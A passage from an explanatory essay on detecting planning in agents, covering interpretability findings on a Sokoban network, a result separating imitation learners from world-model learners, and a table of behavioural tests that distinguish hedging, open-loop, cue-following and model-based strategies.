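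Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Its connections encode how each move changes the position of a box or the player, which is part of a model of the game. The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels (separate grids of activity). Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from earlier moves reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to a random 37 of them reduced the share by 41.3 percent, compared with only 10.5 percent for the 37 other channels.

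The network had trained on 10-by-10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the connections that extend a plan, which is good evidence that they understood what those connections do. They could not interpret 21 of the channels, so their account is incomplete. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but say it is still unknown whether agents in general learn to plan.

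Finding a prediction inside a system isn't enough to show that it plans. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) compares two kinds of system that learn by imitation. One copies a demonstrator's actions directly. The other predicts what will happen next and then infers the action that goes with it. For example, it might brake at a yellow light because it predicts that the car will stop there, as human drivers usually do. Neither system compares stopping with driving on before it acts. Yu proves that if both learn perfectly from the same recordings, they are equally likely to choose any given action.

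A planner has to predict the results of different actions and choose between them. Recordings may not contain enough information to make those predictions. Yu describes a family of environments in which every system that learns only from recordings does worse than the best policy in at least one environment, whereas a system that can also try one informative action can avoid any loss. To test for planning, a researcher could change the predicted result of one action and see whether the system chooses differently.

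The table lists what each strategy would do on its own. Real systems often combine strategies, as the desert annuals do by both hedging and responding to a cue.

| Test | Hedger | Open-loop system | Cue-follower | Model-user | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score individuals as well as the group | The group succeeds much more often than its members | Individuals in the same conditions succeed or fail alike | Individuals succeed when their cues are right | Individuals usually succeed if they have enough information | A memorized answer is also reliable |
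| Remove or falsify a cue | Keeps the same mixture | Continues as before | Stops responding or responds wrongly | Relies on other evidence if it has any | The system may use a cue that nobody tested |
| Interrupt the system or change the dynamics | Keeps the same mixture, which may suit some members | Continues as before and usually fails | Gives its usual response | Finds a new course once it detects the change | Feedback control can recover without a model |
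| Change the goal | Keeps the same mixture | Repeats the same actions | Gives its usual response | Works out a new plan | A system with a good model may plan badly |
| Offer bets at several odds | Mixes its bets in the same proportions at all odds | Makes the same bet at all odds | Changes its bet with the cue but not with the odds | Switches sides near the point where both are equally likely to win | A stored table of bets gives the same results |
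| Alter internal states | May change its mixture, but has no plan to alter | May change its program, but doesn't revise the rest to fit | Responds as if the cue had changed | Revises its plan to fit the altered prediction | The researcher may overlook a model stored in an unexpected form |
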